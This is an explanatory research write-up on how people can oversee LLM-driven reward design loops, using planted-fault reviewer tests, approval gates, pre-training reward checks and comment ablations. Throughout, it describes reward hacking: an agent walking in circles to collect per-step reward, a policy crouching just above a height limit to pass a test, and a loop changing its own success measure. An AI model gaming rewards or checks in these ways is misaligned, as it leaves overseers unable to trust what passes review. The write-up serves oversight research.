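In Eureka's humanoid run, the person noticed a deleted reward term, which a list of changes would have made obvious. Such lists are easy to produce, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help people review reward code. They wouldn't show an error that was already in the approved version, and even a few edits can change behaviour a lot. Showing the approved policy and the new one side by side, from the same starting position, would help reviewers see how much the behaviour has changed.

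### Turning comments into permanent tests

A comment loses its effect if a later revision deletes the code it led to. Software teams prevent this with regression tests, which they rerun after every change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. A reward design loop could add a test for every comment the person wants to keep. After the complaint about the duck walk, for example, a test might run each new policy 100 times and require the torso to stay above a height of 1 in at least 95% of steps. This test checks behaviour, so the language model could rewrite or drop the height penalty as long as the robot still ran upright.

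The language model could draft the test. A person should then confirm that the test fails the policy that prompted the comment and passes a policy they like, because the model can misread a comment when writing a test, as it can when writing a reward.

This proposal is untested, and its main drawback is false alarms. If a loop has 20 tests and each wrongly fails 1% of sound policies, about 18% of sound policies will fail at least one, assuming the errors are independent. False alarms can also make rewards worse. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports that switching off its automatic warning about reward hacking raised success on the KeyCorridor task from 71% to 100%, apparently because false warnings had led to harmful revisions. That comparison used only three runs per version, and results on this task vary a lot.

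A loop that selects policies by their test results may also find one that passes without doing what the person meant, such as a policy that makes a robot crouch just above the height limit. It would be sensible to keep a few tests out of the search and use them only on the final policy.

### Checking a reward before training on it

Tests of behaviour have to wait until a policy exists. CARD can reject some reward functions earlier, by calculating what they would have paid for behaviour that the loop has already recorded. The check works as follows:

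1. The loop trains a policy on the first reward function without a check, since it has no recorded runs yet.
2. It records 100 runs per iteration, some of which succeed at the task and some of which fail.
3. The language model revises the reward function.
4. The loop calculates the average reward per step that each stored run would have earned under the revised function.
5. If successful runs outscore failed ones more than 80% of the time, the loop trains a new policy and stores its runs too.
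6. If not, the loop skips training and tells the language model how often the order was right, with details of two runs.

Sun and colleagues define the strict version of this condition as

$$\min_{\text{successes}}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\;>\;\max_{\text{failures}}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

where $T$ is the length of a run, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount. Under this version, even the worst success has to beat the best failure. The 80% threshold relaxes it to leave the language model more room for changes.

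CARD matched or beat the other automated methods on all 12 tasks that Sun and colleagues tried. Its language model processed about 14,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, compared with Eureka's 663,000. Performance fell on the tasks where they tested removing the check's feedback. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that CARD did worse than the other methods, but CARD used only about a tenth as much training. Neither comparison shows how many good reward functions the check wrongly blocks.

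CARD takes its labels from the environment's success test, so any fault in that test carries over to the check. A humanoid that threw its package to the goal would count as a success. The method could be extended to let a person relabel runs. If the person labelled the throw a failure, the check could block a reward function that rewards throwing more than pushing. Nobody seems to have tried this in a reward design loop. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, whose alignment score also compares a reward function with people's judgements of recorded runs. Participants found selecting rewards about 1.5 times less demanding with the score, and 82% preferred having it to seeing the reward functions alone.

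The threshold is too low for dangerous behaviour. If only a few stored runs injure a patient, a reward function could give all of them high scores and still get 80% of the order right. A person could mark those runs as never allowed to score higher than a successful one.

Averaging per step causes a less obvious problem. Sun and colleagues do it because successful runs often end early, while failures keep collecting reward until time runs out. But training maximises the total. Suppose an agent earns 0.02 for every step forward and 1 for reaching the goal:

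| Stored run | Steps | Steps forward | Total reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50 | 30 | 1.6 | 0.032 |
| Failure | 200 | 190 | 3.8 | 0.019 |

This reward function passes the check because the successful attempt earns more per step, but the agent earns more in total by wandering. A typical discount of 0.99 doesn't change either ordering. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a generated reward that paid the same 0.02 per step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts. Comparing totals as well as averages would catch such cases.

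In Sun and colleagues' printed algorithm, the language model revises the reward once more after the last check, and the loop returns that unchecked version. Anyone who relies on the check for oversight should run it again on the final version.

### Inverse reward design and when to ask a person

All these checks work only if somebody has already objected to a behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to recognise situations the designer may never have considered. It treats a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind, and not as a complete definition of it.

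In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't mention it. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through lava when it first meets some. With inverse reward design, the robot instead considers many possible true rewards and asks how well the behaviour that Alice's reward produced in training would have served each of them. If $w$ is a list of weights for a possible true reward, its probability is

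$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the reward Alice wrote, $P(w)$ is how likely $w$ seemed beforehand, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. The list $\tilde\phi$ describes the behaviour her reward produces in training, such as the average amount of grass the robot crosses. $Z(w)$ corrects for true rewards that would make almost any behaviour look good. Since no training map has lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the evidence doesn't depend on the lava weight. The robot learns that Alice dislikes grass but stays as uncertain about lava as before.

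Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then had the robot choose routes that would be acceptable even under the worst of the plausible rewards. It entered lava much less often than a robot that took the reward literally. Their experiments used simple grid worlds and no human designers. A serious drawback is that the cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this, but didn't test any.

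In a reward design loop, the same calculation could determine when to interrupt a person. Suppose a new policy opens the drawer two seconds faster than the approved one but pulls 100 newtons harder. Let $k$ be the number of seconds the person would give up to avoid each extra 100 newtons. The new policy is better if $k$ is below 2. If the person's approvals so far give no information about $k$, and every value from 0 to 10 is equally plausible, there is an 80% chance that the new policy is worse, even though it has a higher fitness score. The loop should then pause for the person's decision. If the new policy were better for nearly all plausible values of $k$, the loop could continue. This proposal is untested, and the calculation would be much harder for the long, irregular reward functions that language models write.

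Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how to choose the question. In their example, Alice's software buys the right flight in training, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Her final reward reveals only which flight she likes best. The method therefore offers her two reward functions, one that would buy a \$6 overnight flight and one that would buy an \$8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but by choosing the \$8 flight she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. From many possible questions, the method picks the one with the highest

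$$H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. A good question is one whose answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for anyone who knew what Alice wanted. A question that she would answer by tossing a coin scores badly.

In simulations, after as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better results in new environments than Alice's full reward. Mindermann and colleagues simulated the answers with the same formula the method used to interpret them, so real people's answers would probably be less helpful. Their method also can't learn about a feature that never appears in training. For the same reason, a loop that doesn't record contact force would never generate a question about it.

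### Giving the reviewer better evidence

Contact force isn't visible on video, so the most direct remedy is to plot force and speed beside the clip. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* judged the scratching robot's force against an ISO specification for robots that work near people, and a display could mark the same limits. The benchmark offers some indirect evidence that measurements help. Its best method with a model judge, which also gives the judge measured states, clearly outperformed RDA. But the method differs from RDA in four other ways, and the paper's overall comparison can't separate their effects from that of the measurements. Nobody has tested the same display with human reviewers. It would be easy to add in simulation, but a real robot would need sensors fitted, and a crowded screen could distract the reviewer from the video.

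Reviewers could also see a few random losing candidates along with each winner. In the earlier example, where one candidate in ten had a gentle gait that didn't affect its fitness, a person who watches only the five winners of a Eureka run has a 41% chance of seeing at least one gentle gait. Adding two random losers per iteration raises the chance to 79%. If the clips come in random order and without scores, frequent preferences for losing candidates would also suggest that the fitness function measures the wrong thing. The extra clips would probably contain more visible faults than the winners, which might reduce the low-prevalence effect. Adding them triples the viewing time, and the method is untested in reward design.

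### Decisions that need a person's approval

If a loop can change its own measure of success, a later policy may count as an improvement only because the measure changed. For example, RDA's language model added a requirement that a humanoid push a package with its hands. The model could instead propose such changes and a person could decide whether to adopt them. Before deciding, the person could see which earlier policies would rank higher or lower under the new measure.

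This rule might reduce performance only slightly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, letting a model revise the subtasks along with the reward did not clearly help. But the measure shouldn't be frozen completely, because the benchmark team found that some of its own task descriptions were inaccurate. The effect of reserving these changes for people is untested.

Designers could go further and make the whole loop wait for approval. At present, a loop may carry on when the person says nothing, so silence counts as consent. If the loop stopped instead, the person would have a real chance to refuse. Rejecting a result should take no more work than approving it, so a single click could restore the last approved version without requiring a comment. This would have helped on two of CARD's tasks, where performance fell considerably after the third iteration. Sun and colleagues suspect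 that the language model made unwanted changes to an already good reward function.

Requiring frequent approvals slows reward design and can lead reviewers to approve automatically. Training on CARD's quickest tasks takes about half an hour, so five rounds fit into an afternoon, but they take most of a working week if the reviewer answers once a day. Experience with coding agents also suggests that people approve most routine requests without checking them closely. It is therefore better to require approval only for a changed fitness function, a reward function that fails a permanent test, and the first use of a policy on a real robot. No study compares these arrangements for reward design loops.

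### Planting known faults

A company can find out how often its reviewers catch bad results by planting some. Researchers did this with mammograms, and Anthropic did it with dangerous commands. For reward design, the test could start from reward functions whose policies have passed independent measurements. An engineer then adds a known fault to some of them, such as a penalty with the wrong sign, a missing limit on force or a term that reads the wrong joint. The team trains a policy on every version so that the reviewer sees real videos. The team also confirms that the faults make the behaviour unacceptable, because some might never affect the policy, and those would test only whether people can find errors in code.

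Reviewers should know that planted faults may appear, but not when. The faults should appear among ordinary work, at different points in a session and at a realistic frequency. A special test in which half the policies are bad would probably make reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers should also give a reason for each rejection, because if a robot causes pain and a reviewer rejects it only for moving too slowly, the reviewer hasn't noticed the pain. Nobody should use a policy with a planted fault after the test.

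Suppose two reviewers each see the same 20 faulty and 80 sound reward functions, with their policies.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rewards rejected | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Sound rewards rejected | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Total approved | 77 | 90 |
| Sound rewards among those approved | 72 of 77 (94%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |

Before review, 80% of the rewards were sound. Of the rewards Reviewer A approved, 94% were sound, so A's approval is informative. Reviewer B rejected sound and unsound rewards at the same 10% rate, so the share of sound rewards among those B approved was still 80%. B's approval therefore gives no information about whether a reward is sound.

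With only 20 faulty rewards, the estimates are rough. The 95% intervals are about 53% to 89% for A's catch rate and about 3% to 30% for B's, so B might be slightly better than chance. A larger test would settle this and show which kinds of fault each reviewer misses. Training the extra policies takes most of the resources. Bad candidates from earlier searches could replace some of the planted ones, but using only low-fitness candidates would leave out the faults that the fitness function misses.

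The same test can evaluate the other measures. If half the reviewers see force readings and half see only video, the difference in their catch rates shows whether the readings help.

### Real, withheld and shuffled comments

A reviewer may describe every fault correctly and still have no influence, because the language model ignores the comments or because training would have fixed the faults anyway. To test for this, researchers could run copies of the loop that differ only in what happens to the comments.

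Every copy starts from the same reward function and uses the same language model, number of candidates and amount of training. A person watches the policy and writes a comment in every round of every copy. The system then does one of three things:

- It passes the real comment to the language model.
- It withholds the comment and sends "please improve this reward" instead.
- It sends a shuffled comment, which somebody wrote about a different run of the same task.

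The reviewers agree beforehand that some of their comments may go unused, but they don't know which. They also write down the result each comment should produce, such as a higher torso or a lower peak force. The researchers then measure that property in the final policies. If people have to judge it, they shouldn't know which copy each policy came from.

| Result for the property that the comments were about | Likely explanation |
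|---|---|
| All three conditions are alike | The comments have little or no effect |
| Real and shuffled comments are equally good, and both beat withheld ones | Any plausible remark helps, whatever it is about |
| Real comments beat both alternatives | The content of the comments changes the policy |

Shuffled comments should come from runs with different faults, since "keep the torso upright" would be good advice for many humanoids.

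The closest precedent is an experiment in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, although all its feedback was automatic. On KeyCorridor, agents succeeded 86.7% of the time when the language model received training numbers, a fixed list of common failures and a diagnosis of the current run. The success rate was 70.7% without the diagnosis and 11.5% with only the numbers. The fixed list resembles a shuffled comment, because it is sensible advice that isn't about the current run. The diagnosis may have added 16 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −14 to 47.

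That experiment used ten runs per condition. If human comments had an effect of 16 points and results varied as much as they did there, researchers would need about 80 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With three conditions, five rounds, one candidate per round and half an hour of training per candidate, the experiment would take about 600 hours of training and 1,200 comments. It could be much smaller if it measured something more specific than success. For example, a comment about the height of a robot's torso should have a clearer effect on that height than on the success rate.
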